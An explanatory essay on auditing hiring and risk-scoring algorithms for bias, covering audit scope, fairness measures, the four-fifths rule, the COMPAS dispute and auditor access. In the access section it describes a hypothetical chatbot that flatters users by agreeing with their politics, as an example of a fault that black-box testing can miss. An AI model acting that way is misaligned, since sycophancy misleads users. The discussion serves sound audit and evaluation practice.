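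*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that a model's scores can be biased even if its target is fair. Suppose that public service predicts good work and that women do more public service, but the model has no information about applicants' public service. The model may then give weight to other details that differ between men's and women's applications, because they partly stand in for the missing information. The paper suggests this as an alternative explanation for a widely reported case of bias in a company's hiring algorithm, which people usually blame on past hiring decisions. The two causes are hard to tell apart in practice, so the scope should specify whether the auditor is to explain a difference in scores or only measure it.

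### Criterion audits

When a law requires an audit, the auditor can begin with the law's requirements. Lam and colleagues, who all work for the audit firm BABL AI, call this a criterion audit. An independent auditor breaks a law or standard down into conditions that can be checked against evidence, and gives an opinion on whether each is met.

For New York City's Local Law 144 they wrote 14 criteria in three parts:

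- **Disparate impact** (eight criteria). The company must define the tool, the data, the groups and what counts as a favourable outcome, and must justify its choices. If it leaves out a very small group, as the city's rules allow, it has to explain why and show the group's size and selection rate.
- **Governance** (three criteria). A named person or committee must be responsible for the risk of bias, have influence over changes to the product, and have carried out these duties before the audit began.
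- **Risk assessment** (three criteria). The company must have assessed the tool's risks within the past year and considered how they affect different people.

The law explicitly requires only the disparate impact analysis. Lam and colleagues added the rest because they think a reader can't judge the numbers without knowing how the company manages bias. The addition is sensible, though BABL AI sells these audits and so may profit from a wider scope. Someone doing a good risk assessment might have asked whether health-care costs were a fair measure of need, which an impact ratio could not show.

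In the audit that Lam and colleagues propose, the company does its own testing and submits the evidence. The auditor reviews the documents, interviews staff and verifies important claims, for example by watching someone repeat a calculation. The published report gives a result for each criterion and an overall pass or fail. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may not be independent enough to judge them, though they accept that direct testing may be a better guard against rubber-stamping. When the company also chooses and pays the auditor, rubber-stamping seems the greater danger, so direct testing is safer.

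An open-ended investigation starts with a concern and follows the evidence. The health-care study was closer to this, since no law required the researchers to count chronic conditions. This approach can uncover problems that nobody thought to include in a standard, but it is harder to repeat across many vendors and may produce a list of risks with no verdict. Criterion audits are easier to compare, but a tool can pass one and still do harm that the criteria don't cover. For a tool that affects many people, it is worth reserving some of the budget for questions outside the criteria.

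### Who should set the criteria

Criteria set by a regulator apply equally to every company and have some democratic authority. They can also be narrow, as in Local Law 144, which covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. Lam and colleagues warn that overly restrictive rules turn an audit into a checklist, while very broad ones may change little.

The auditee knows the job and the tool best, and auditors have the technical knowledge, but both have commercial reasons to choose a test that the tool will pass.

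People affected by an AI system may see problems that others overlook. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no AI training to write tests for a credit-rating model. In sessions of about 95 minutes, the participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen of these applied a standard measure unchanged, and 13 of those 15 concerned traits that the law does not protect, such as having an unskilled job. One participant wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use this credit data typically protect only the young.

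The participants' criteria also had weaknesses. Ten of the 47 only barred certain information from the model. A rule like that would not have caught the bias in the health-care algorithm, which never used race. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through a university.

In a larger study, *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 110 non-experts assessed 13 government uses of AI. They applied their values consistently, and their risk ratings were in line with experts'. However, those who noticed bias did not always make it a priority when asked what the design should focus on.

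The two studies suggest that affected people are good at identifying harms and groups, but there is less evidence that they can choose measures and priorities unaided. The law could reasonably set minimum criteria, with the auditor adding to them after consulting the people affected. The auditee should be able to correct facts but not veto criteria.

### Whether auditors should question the objective

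Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to go further. They argue that an audit that begins after an organisation has chosen its objective can make an unfair policy look respectable, which they call "bias laundering". Their "power test" asks:

1. Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
2. Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
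3. Who benefits, and who bears the errors and costs? A system may save an agency money by leaving applicants with more paperwork and appeals.
4. Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

One objection is that an auditor has no mandate to judge an organisation's goals. In Britain, the *National Audit Act 1983* lets the state's auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a public body uses its resources, but not question the merits of its policy objectives. In *The Comptroller and Auditor General powers* (2016), the National Audit Office calls this limit vital to its independence and objectivity. A bias auditor who campaigned against a client's goals might similarly lose the trust of people who shared them.

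The objection is strong when an auditor rules on whether a hospital should ration extra care or an employer should automate hiring. It is much weaker when the auditor asks whether cost is a good measure of need, because this tests whether the tool does what its users want. An auditor can also answer most of the power test with facts, by reporting who chose the target, who saves money and how many appeals succeeded, without saying whether the policy is right. There is more reason to disclose these facts about a private vendor than about a government department, since ministers answer to Parliament for their objectives and a vendor does not.

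### A scope statement for a hiring tool

For an imaginary employer that uses a résumé-scoring tool to fill call-centre jobs, the scope could read as follows:

> This audit covers version 4.2 of the tool, at the pass mark of 60 that the employer used throughout the period. It includes everyone who applied for a call-centre job in New York City between 1 October 2025 and 30 September 2026, with separate results for each job title. The auditor will measure whether the tool recommended each applicant and whether a recruiter then offered an interview. The harm examined is a lower chance of an interview for people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity, or any combination of these, or for people aged 40 or over. The auditor will compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, using the four-fifths rule, and with the same group's rate in 2024, when recruiters worked without the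 tool. The tool predicts supervisors' ratings, but the employer wants staff who solve customers' problems. The auditor will therefore check whether employees from different groups who had similar scores resolve similar shares of their calls. The audit does not cover final job offers, other versions of the tool or the causes of any difference. Local Law 144 sets the minimum criteria. After interviewing applicants and recruiters, the auditor added age and the check on resolved calls. The employer may correct factual errors but may not change the criteria.

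## Choosing the measures of bias

Once the scope is agreed, the auditor has to choose which measures of bias to calculate. A tool can pass one reasonable test and fail another on the same data, so this choice can decide the result of the audit.

Most measures start by sorting the members of each group into four categories. For a hiring tool, "qualified" means the person would do the job well.

| | Recommended | Not recommended |
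|---|---|---|
| Qualified | True positives (TP) | False negatives (FN) |
| Not qualified | False positives (FP) | True negatives (TN) |

"Positive" only means that the tool picked the person out. That helps a job applicant, but a defendant whom a tool marks as likely to reoffend may have to stay in jail.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

The simplest measures ignore whether anyone was qualified:

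> Selection rate = (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group
>
> Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Auditors use these measures to protect each group's share of the opportunities. Researchers call equal selection rates statistical parity or demographic parity. The impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates, is practical in hiring because it requires only the tool's decisions and each applicant's group, and employers often have no other data.

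However, a tool could pick the best men and choose women at random, and still have a perfect impact ratio of 1.0 if it selected the same share of each. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool recommends 96% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.94, but it rejects women two and a half times as often as men (10% against 4%), so it is worth reporting the rates as well as the ratio.

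The result also depends on which group the others are compared with. The *Aequitas* toolkit lets users compare each group with, for example, the largest group or a historically favoured one. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A, 42% of group B, which is the largest, and 38% of group C. Group C's selection rate is 0.90 times group B's but only 0.76 times group A's.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule would flag group C, because it always compares each group's rate with the highest rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which Constangy's *The Big Ten* dates to 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, issued the guidelines with other federal agencies. The agencies meant the rule as a practical way to focus on serious gaps, and it was never a legal definition of discrimination.

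A tool can be unlawful even if its ratio is above 0.8. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice. If an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but a gap of 800 people is far too large to be due to chance. Using a tool that marks women down for being women is disparate treatment, whatever the ratio.

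A ratio below 0.8 does not make a tool unlawful either, since an employer can defend a selection procedure that is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to lift 100 pounds. The requirement may exclude more women than men, but it is legal if the business needs it.

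A fixed threshold also does not account for group size. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that this produces false alarms in small groups and missed problems in large ones, so an auditor also has to allow for sampling error.

The rule's official status is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, is unconstitutional, and so are the Guidelines. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the Office objected that making employers liable for unequal effects alone pushes them to take race into account. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretation. The government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective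 date in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when National Law Review reported on the plan.

The opinion does not amend Title VII, and people can still bring disparate-impact claims under that law and state laws. However, the Supreme Court is due to hear a disparate-impact case that may affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

New York City's audits do not depend on the federal rule. Local Law 144 requires impact ratios but sets no pass mark (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, *Local Law 144*, 2023). An auditor who wants to keep using 0.8 should write the number into the audit criteria and explain the choice rather than just cite the Guidelines, which may soon be withdrawn.

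### Error rates, precision and calibration

Other measures take into account whether the tool was right:

> True positive rate = TP ÷ (TP + FN)
>
> False positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)
>
> Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

When true positive rates are equal, qualified people from each group have the same chance of being recommended, which researchers often call equal opportunity. The true positive rate and the false negative rate add up to 100%, so a tool that finds 80% of qualified people misses 20%.

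Equal false positive rates matter most when being flagged is a burden. If a benefits agency uses a tool to flag possible fraud for investigation, equal false positive rates mean that honest claimants are equally likely to be flagged whichever group they belong to. A tool with equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates satisfies "equalised odds", also known as error rate balance.

Equal precision means that a recommendation is equally reliable for each group. If 90% of the recommended women do well in the job but only 70% of the recommended men do, the tool may have held women to a higher standard.

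Calibration applies the same idea to every score, not just those above a pass mark:

> Share qualified among members of group A with score *s* = share qualified among members of group B with score *s*, for every *s*

A stricter version of calibration also requires the score to be a correct probability, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% are qualified. Calibration protects people from being misjudged when a decision-maker reads a score the same way for every group. For example, ProPublica found that among people whom a criminal risk tool rated high-risk, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who treated the rating as equivalent for both would have overestimated the women's risk of reoffending.

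Calibration is a weak safeguard on its own. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, and a tool scores every member of A at 50% and every member of B at 20%. The scores are correct as probabilities, but a pass mark of 40% would admit all of A and reject all of B, including the qualified fifth.

A calibrated tool can also have unequal precision. If most recommended members of one group score about 90% and most of the other group's score about 60%, recommendations for the first group will be right more often, even though a given score means the same thing for both groups. Unequal precision is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the tool applied different standards.

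### The missing true outcomes

To calculate a true positive rate, an auditor needs to know how many qualified people the tool rejected. Employers rarely know this, because they never see rejected applicants at work. Precision is easier to calculate because it requires outcomes only for the people the tool recommended, but recruiters will have turned down some of them too. The health-care algorithm was an unusual case because the hospital had health records for patients whether or not they got extra care.

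An employer could fill part of the gap by hiring a few applicants at random from below the pass mark, although few employers would agree to this. More cheaply, experienced recruiters could judge a sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores or the applicants' names. Their judgements may also be biased, so the auditor should describe the result as agreement with recruiters, not accuracy.

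### Individual and counterfactual measures

Equal rates across groups can hide unfair treatment of individuals. A tool might give women too much credit for one feature and too little for another. The two errors could cancel out in the selection rate for women, even though some women were unfairly rejected.

Individual fairness requires a tool to treat similar people similarly. Ferrara gives the formula that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced:

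> *D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are two applicants, and *M* gives the tool's result for each. The difference between their results, *D*, must be no greater than the difference between the applicants themselves, *d*. The auditor does not need true outcomes, but someone has to define *d*, for example by deciding how many years of experience are worth as much as a degree. People disagree about that, so the measure is hard to use.

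Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have got the same result if they had belonged to a different group:

> Result for this person had she been a woman = result for this person had she been a man

Auditors run matched-input tests, such as changing the name on a résumé and running the tool again, but these tests don't fully measure counterfactual fairness. If a woman has a career break because she had children, changing her name leaves the break in place. An auditor would need a causal model of how sex affects careers to estimate whether she would have had the break as a man. Counterfactual fairness comes closest to what many people mean by the absence of discrimination, but the accuracy of the result depends on the causal model.

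Ferrara also describes a test of how a tool arrives at its scores. The auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If it predicts better than chance, the way the tool scores people depends on group membership, at least indirectly. The test can catch errors that cancel out, but it would also flag a tool that gave higher scores for relevant experience if men had more of it. It is better for finding features to investigate than for deciding whether a tool passes.

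### Why the measures conflict

Measures of bias can conflict even when a tool works well. For example, suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B. The tool recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of its recommendations in each group are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
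| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 10 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified member of group A is four times as likely to get a recommendation as an unqualified member of group B. The impact ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Even a perfect tool, which recommended all the qualified applicants and nobody else, would have an impact ratio of 0.4.

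Equalising one measure between the groups would worsen another. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, the tool would have to recommend 16 of the group's unqualified applicants instead of 4. If it still recommended 16 qualified applicants, its precision for group B would fall to 50%. To equalise selection rates at 50%, it would have to recommend at least 30 unqualified applicants from group B, because the group has only 20 qualified ones.

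An identity links these quantities. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, known as the base rate, then:

> False positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

The number of true positives is the true positive rate times the number of qualified people. At 80% precision, there is one false positive for every four true positives, a ratio of (1 − precision) ÷ precision = 0.25. Dividing the number of false positives by the number of unqualified people gives the false positive rate. This rate equals the ratio of qualified to unqualified people, times 0.25, times the true positive rate, which is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B.

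Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the identity to prove that when two groups have different base rates, a tool with equal precision for both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates for both, unless it makes no mistakes.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

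- The scores are correct as probabilities within each group.
- People who turn out to be positive have the same average score in each group.
- People who turn out to be negative have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. They can nearly hold only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the tool with human judges would not avoid the conflict.

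A difference in base rates may explain only part of a gap in error rates. If the base rates in the example were 50% and 45%, with everything else the same, the false positive rates would be 20% and 16%. An auditee that claims a much wider gap is mathematically unavoidable should have to show how much the base rates differ and that the difference is real, since biased records can make base rates appear to differ when they do not.

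### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, the risk tool that Northpointe sold to courts, made the conflict widely known. COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial cases, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk".

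| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: rated higher risk among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: rated low risk among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: rearrested among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant, the brand that now sells the Northpointe software, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion. It argued that the tool had predictive parity, another name for equal precision. ProPublica agreed that precision was about the same for both groups, but answered that the mistakes still fell mainly on Black defendants.

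Both sides had described the tool correctly. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and had roughly equal precision at cut-offs of 4 and above, but that its error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs. Critics had said that ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but raising it did not remove the imbalance. With base rates of 51% and 39%, no cut-off could have satisfied both sides.

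With equal error rates, the same rating would have meant a noticeably different risk depending on race. If both groups had matched the false positive and false negative rates for all defendants (32% and 37%), about 67% of the Black defendants rated higher risk would have been rearrested, compared with 56% of the white defendants.

The data also had problems. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected precision but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. A deeper problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a calibrated score will reproduce that difference.

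Which measure matters more depends on what happens to people rated higher risk. Chouldechova shows that if the rating brings a fixed extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white people who do not reoffend equals the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. For example, if a higher-risk rating added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about 6.4 more days there on average than their white counterparts. A court could halve that difference by halving the extra time, without changing the tool. If the rating instead brought help with housing or addiction, a false positive would do little harm, and the main concern would be the people the tool missed.

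An audit of a tool like COMPAS should report both calibration and error rates. Without calibration, the same score can mean different things for different groups, so a judge can't sensibly use it. Error rates are needed too because calibration doesn't show who is jailed by mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also call calibration crucial for a risk tool, but accept that it may still be important to know about unequal errors.

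### New York City's measure for scoring tools

Many hiring tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the pass mark. For these tools, Local Law 144 replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

> Scoring rate = members of the group with a score above the median for all applicants ÷ everyone in the group
>
> Impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest scoring rate of any group

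The city's first draft compared groups' average scores, a poor measure because averages can be close even when pass rates are far apart. If one group averages 62 and another 68, the ratio of the averages is 0.91, yet a pass mark of 65 could exclude most of the lower-scoring group. Using the median score as the pass mark is better, and it lets an auditor combine data from employers with different pass marks. But it amounts to assuming that every employer accepts half of its applicants.

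Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 18 from one group and 2 from the other. The selection rates are then 18% and 2%, and the impact ratio at the employer's actual cut-off is 0.11. The published audit would show no difference between the groups, even though one group got nine times as many interviews as the other.

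Filippi and colleagues, who work for the AI auditing company Holistic AI, show how this can happen with ordinary-looking scores. Two groups can have the same average and median while one group's scores are more spread out. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50, and the standard deviations are 8 and 12, the median measure gives 1.0. But at a pass mark of 66, about 2.3% of the first group and 9.1% of the second pass, a ratio of 0.25.

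They also tested the measure on scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that used a pass mark of 50 out of 100. They checked each of the ten models the company had trained for bias by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, the results from the median measure and the real pass mark fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group. The median measure missed a problem in three of these cases and raised a false alarm in the other.

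One of the three misses was marginal, with a ratio of 0.80 at the median and 0.79 at the real pass mark. The other two, both for candidates of two or more ethnicities, were more serious, with ratios of 0.85 and 0.88 at the median but 0.75 and 0.78 at the pass mark. The agreement in the other 16 comparisons is reassuring, but this company's pass mark was in the middle of the scale, and employers who take only the top few per cent have more reason to worry about misses.

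Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off and then reporting either the average or the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. The average can be above 0.8 even when the ratio is below 0.8 at many cut-offs. With one of the models, candidates of two or more ethnicities had an average ratio of 0.83, but their ratio reached 0.8 at only 65% of cut-offs. A graph of the ratio at every cut-off would be more useful, because employers could look up the ratio at the cut-off they use.

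An auditor who knows the employer's pass mark should use it, and Filippi and colleagues agree. Under Local Law 144, the auditor must still report the median measure, but can also report the ratio at the employer's pass mark.

### Matching the measure to the decision

When the *Aequitas* team asked data scientists and policymakers to try the toolkit, both groups complained that it offered too many measures and no guidance on choosing between them. The team responded with a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a measure. One question is whether the decision will help people or hurt them. If it helps, the auditor should look at the people the AI system wrongly passes over, and if it hurts, at the people it wrongly picks out.

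The choice of measure also depends on the number of places available. In one of the team's projects, a US city had 150 places in a programme to prevent reoffending and about 400,000 people to choose from. The model picked 0.055% of African Americans and 0.028% of white people, so it seemed to favour African Americans. The team instead used the false omission rate, FN ÷ (FN + TN), which is the share of people passed over who went on to reoffend. It was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, which the team read as bias against African Americans.

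That reading is doubtful. The programme had so few places that it passed over almost everyone, so each group's false omission rate was almost the same as its overall reoffending rate, and no model could have changed it much. It is more informative to compare the places each group received with the number of its members who reoffended. On that measure the groups were fairly close, with the model picking about one African American for every 100 who reoffended and about 0.8 white people for every 100 who did.

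The table below starts from the tree's distinction between help and harm, and adds the data that each measure requires.

| Decision | Harm to look for | Measure | True outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening applicants when only decisions are on record | One group gets fewer interviews | Impact ratio at the real pass mark | None |
| Scoring applicants for employers with different pass marks | A gap appears only at some pass marks | Impact ratio at every cut-off | None |
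| Screening applicants when their ability is known | Qualified people from one group miss out | True positive rate | For everyone qualified, including those rejected |
| Flagging people for fraud checks or detention | Innocent people from one group are flagged more often | False positive rate | For everyone innocent, including those not flagged |
| Choosing a few premises for inspection | Inspections of one group's premises find less wrong | Precision | For inspected premises only |
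| Giving a judge or doctor a score to interpret | The same score means different things | Calibration | For people at every score |
| Sharing out a few places in a support programme | One group gets less help than its needs justify | Places compared with need | A measure of need for everyone |
| Scoring an individual's application | A person loses out because of a protected trait | Counterfactual or matched-input test | None, but the auditor must be able to rerun the tool |

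A single tool may need more than one measure. For a hiring tool, an impact ratio is the practical minimum, and precision among the people hired is also useful if the employer keeps performance records.

### Fixing the measures in advance

An auditor who chooses measures after seeing the results can support almost any verdict with true statements. In the two-group example, the auditor could truthfully report either that the tool's recommendations are "equally reliable for both groups" or that it "recommends group B at 40% of group A's rate". An auditee paying for the report will prefer the first. A hostile auditor could look for the second, so fixing the measures beforehand protects the auditee too.

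Before opening the data, the auditor should write down the measures, groups, cut-offs and thresholds, and state which measure will determine the verdict if the results conflict. Ranking the measures means deciding which of the tool's mistakes matter most, which is much easier to do fairly before anyone knows which ranking would let the tool pass.

If the measures are set in advance, a vendor who knows them can adjust the tool to pass. For instance, the vendor could equalize two groups' median scores but leave a large gap among the top scorers. To prevent this, the auditor can lodge a dated plan with a third party and show it to the vendor only after receiving the data and a fixed version of the tool. The auditor can still investigate unexpected findings, but the report should say that the extra analysis was not in the plan.

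## Obtaining access and data

An auditor can calculate the planned measures only if someone supplies the evidence. The kind of access also limits which conclusions the auditor can support, so the auditor and whoever supplies the evidence should agree on access before work starts.

### What each kind of access shows

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs only | That a particular unequal result occurred | How common it is |
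| Queries to the system | How the tool responds to chosen inputs | Who really applies, and what the employer does next |
| Decision logs | Selection rates and impact ratios in real use | Why the rates differ |
| Training data and documents | What the developer aimed for and where bias may have entered | How the finished model behaves |
| The model itself | How it turns inputs into scores | What happened to real applicants |

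These kinds of access complement each other. An auditor who has the whole model but no logs can't tell how many women the employer rejected. The researchers who studied the health-care algorithm had to know that it predicted costs and also needed patients' health records, and they couldn't have obtained either from queries alone.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least be able to query the system. Queries produce evidence about the exact model in use, whereas the same training data can produce many different models. Auditors can also query a model before its release and reuse a test after the developer changes the model's design. Outsiders can sometimes query a system without permission, for example through a sock puppet audit, in which researchers create fake accounts on a platform.

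Documents can reveal questionable choices that a tester might not think to look for. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it, but would still have had to test the live system to measure its effect.

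### Whether queries are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with black-box access, who can only query a system, will miss serious problems. White-box access lets auditors inspect and retrain the model, and grey-box access gives them a partial view of its workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, data and the developer's test results.

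Their case against relying on queries has several parts:

- An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the choice of inputs affects the result.
- The auditor can't examine components separately. A filter on the output might hide a fault in the model behind it.
- A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions and leave the underlying fault in place.
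- A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning.
- Queries give little help in explaining or repairing a fault.

White-box access helps with several of these problems. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would change the output, and so search for failures directly instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can only collect conversations in which it doesn't do this. One with white-box access can also train a second model to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's internal calculations. If the second model fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't adapt its answers to users' politics. An auditor could run the same check for applicants' sex on a résumé-scoring tool. A successful prediction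 would be less informative, because the tool might hold the information without using it.

Much of the evidence in the paper comes from large language and image models, so it applies to some hiring tools better than others. If a tool takes ten yes-or-no answers, there are only 1,024 possible applications, and an auditor can submit all of them. A tool that reads free-text résumés has far too many possible inputs for that.

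Cen and Alur agree that queries are not always sufficient, but they think full access is often unnecessary. They doubt that an audit under Local Law 144 needs more than queries if the auditor knows what the applicants are like, because the law concerns outcomes. That seems right for impact ratios, but an auditor who wants to explain a gap or rule out hidden bias needs more access. Casper and colleagues reasonably ask that every audit disclose what access the auditor had.

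### Secrecy, security and privacy

Companies have three main reasons to resist giving auditors access. Their methods are trade secrets, and Cen and Alur say the training procedure is arguably the most valuable of them. A leaked model could help competitors or criminals. Decision logs also contain personal data about applicants, who never agreed to let outsiders see it.

Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They argue that precautions can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that developers already accept from their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. They describe several:

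- **Remote access.** The auditor runs analyses through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem, since some innocent-looking requests could let an auditor reconstruct the model.
- **Mock copies.** The auditor receives an imitation of the model and data, writes tests on it, and submits the tests to be run on the real ones.
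- **Secure rooms.** The auditor works at the developer's premises and takes away only agreed results. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, with the International Atomic Energy Agency employing over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **Contracts and professional rules.** Auditors accept confidentiality terms, as financial auditors do.

Another solution is to vet the people instead of restricting the tools. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms.

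In most of these arrangements, the developer controls the system that the auditor sees, as pymetrics did when it set up the virtual machine for the Northeastern team. The auditor should therefore send some of the same inputs to the live product and check that the scores match.

### Historical data and test data

Historical data are records of decisions made with the tool. They reflect the people who applied, the pass mark the employer used and the recruiters' interventions, so they are the best evidence of the tool's effects in use. They do not exist before launch, and they may include too few members of a small group to support a conclusion about it.

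Test data are data from outside the tool's actual use, such as invented résumés or records borrowed from another setting. An auditor can use them before the tool is released, include many people from small groups, and change one detail at a time. However, they can't show the tool's impact ratio in use unless the test group resembles the real applicants.

Suppose a tool recommends 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, regardless of sex. Both the test set and the real applicants consist of 100 men and 100 women:

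| | Test set | Real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced men | 50 | 75 |
| Experienced women | 50 | 25 |
| Men recommended | 40 | 50 |
| Women recommended | 40 | 30 |
| Impact ratio for women | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The test correctly shows that the tool treats equally experienced men and women alike. It does not measure how many women get recommended in practice, because whoever built the test set decided how much experience the women in it would have. Test data also do not show whether recruiters ignore the tool or change its pass mark.

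Local Law 144 allows auditors to use test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. This exception is open to misuse. The published summary must explain why the auditor did not use historical data and where the test data came from. As Cen and Alur note, the rules don't specify how to build a test set, so two auditors could reach different results for the same tool.

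They also show that the burden of proof affects how much data an auditee will hand over. If a tool selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the gap could easily be due to chance, but the same gap could not if the tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. An employer with a biased tool therefore has a reason to supply only the 20 records if the auditor presumes that the tool is fair until the data show otherwise, and a reason to supply more if the auditor presumes that it is biased. Local Law 144 doesn't specify which presumption applies, so the audit contract should require the employer to supply records of every decision from a fixed period.

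### How auditors learn people's groups

The best source of demographic data is usually the applicants themselves. Most people who played pymetrics' games stated their sex and ethnicity. But people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer, since anyone who fears discrimination has a reason to leave the question blank.

An auditor can also link the decisions to other records. Personnel files are convenient but leave out rejected applicants. A national statistics office may hold data on nearly everyone, and it could match the records itself and return only the totals for each group. Mismatched names and dates of birth will still cause some errors.

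When neither source is available, an auditor can estimate each person's group from their name and address. First names are a rough guide to sex. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common American method, estimates ethnicity from a person's surname and the ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood.

Suppose an applicant lives in a neighbourhood of 1,000 people, 400 from group A and 600 from group B. Nationally, 3% of group A and 0.5% of group B have her surname. The neighbourhood should then contain about 12 people from group A with that surname and 3 from group B, so the chance that she belongs to group A is 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

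> Chance of A = (0.4 × 0.03) ÷ (0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.005) = 0.012 ÷ 0.015 = 0.8

The calculation assumes that within each group the surname is as common in this neighbourhood as elsewhere, and that people from the two groups are equally likely to apply. If people from group B were twice as likely to apply, there would be 6 of them for every 12 from group A, and the chance would fall to 67%.

### How wrong guesses distort the results

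Random errors make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a tool selects 35 of 100 people from group A and 50 of 100 from group B, a true impact ratio of 0.70. The auditor puts 20 people from each group in the wrong one, and they are typical of their real groups:

- The people labelled A are 80 from A and 20 from B, of whom the tool selected 28 + 10 = 38.
- The people labelled B are 80 from B and 20 from A, of whom the tool selected 40 + 7 = 47.

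The measured ratio is 38% ÷ 47%, or 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

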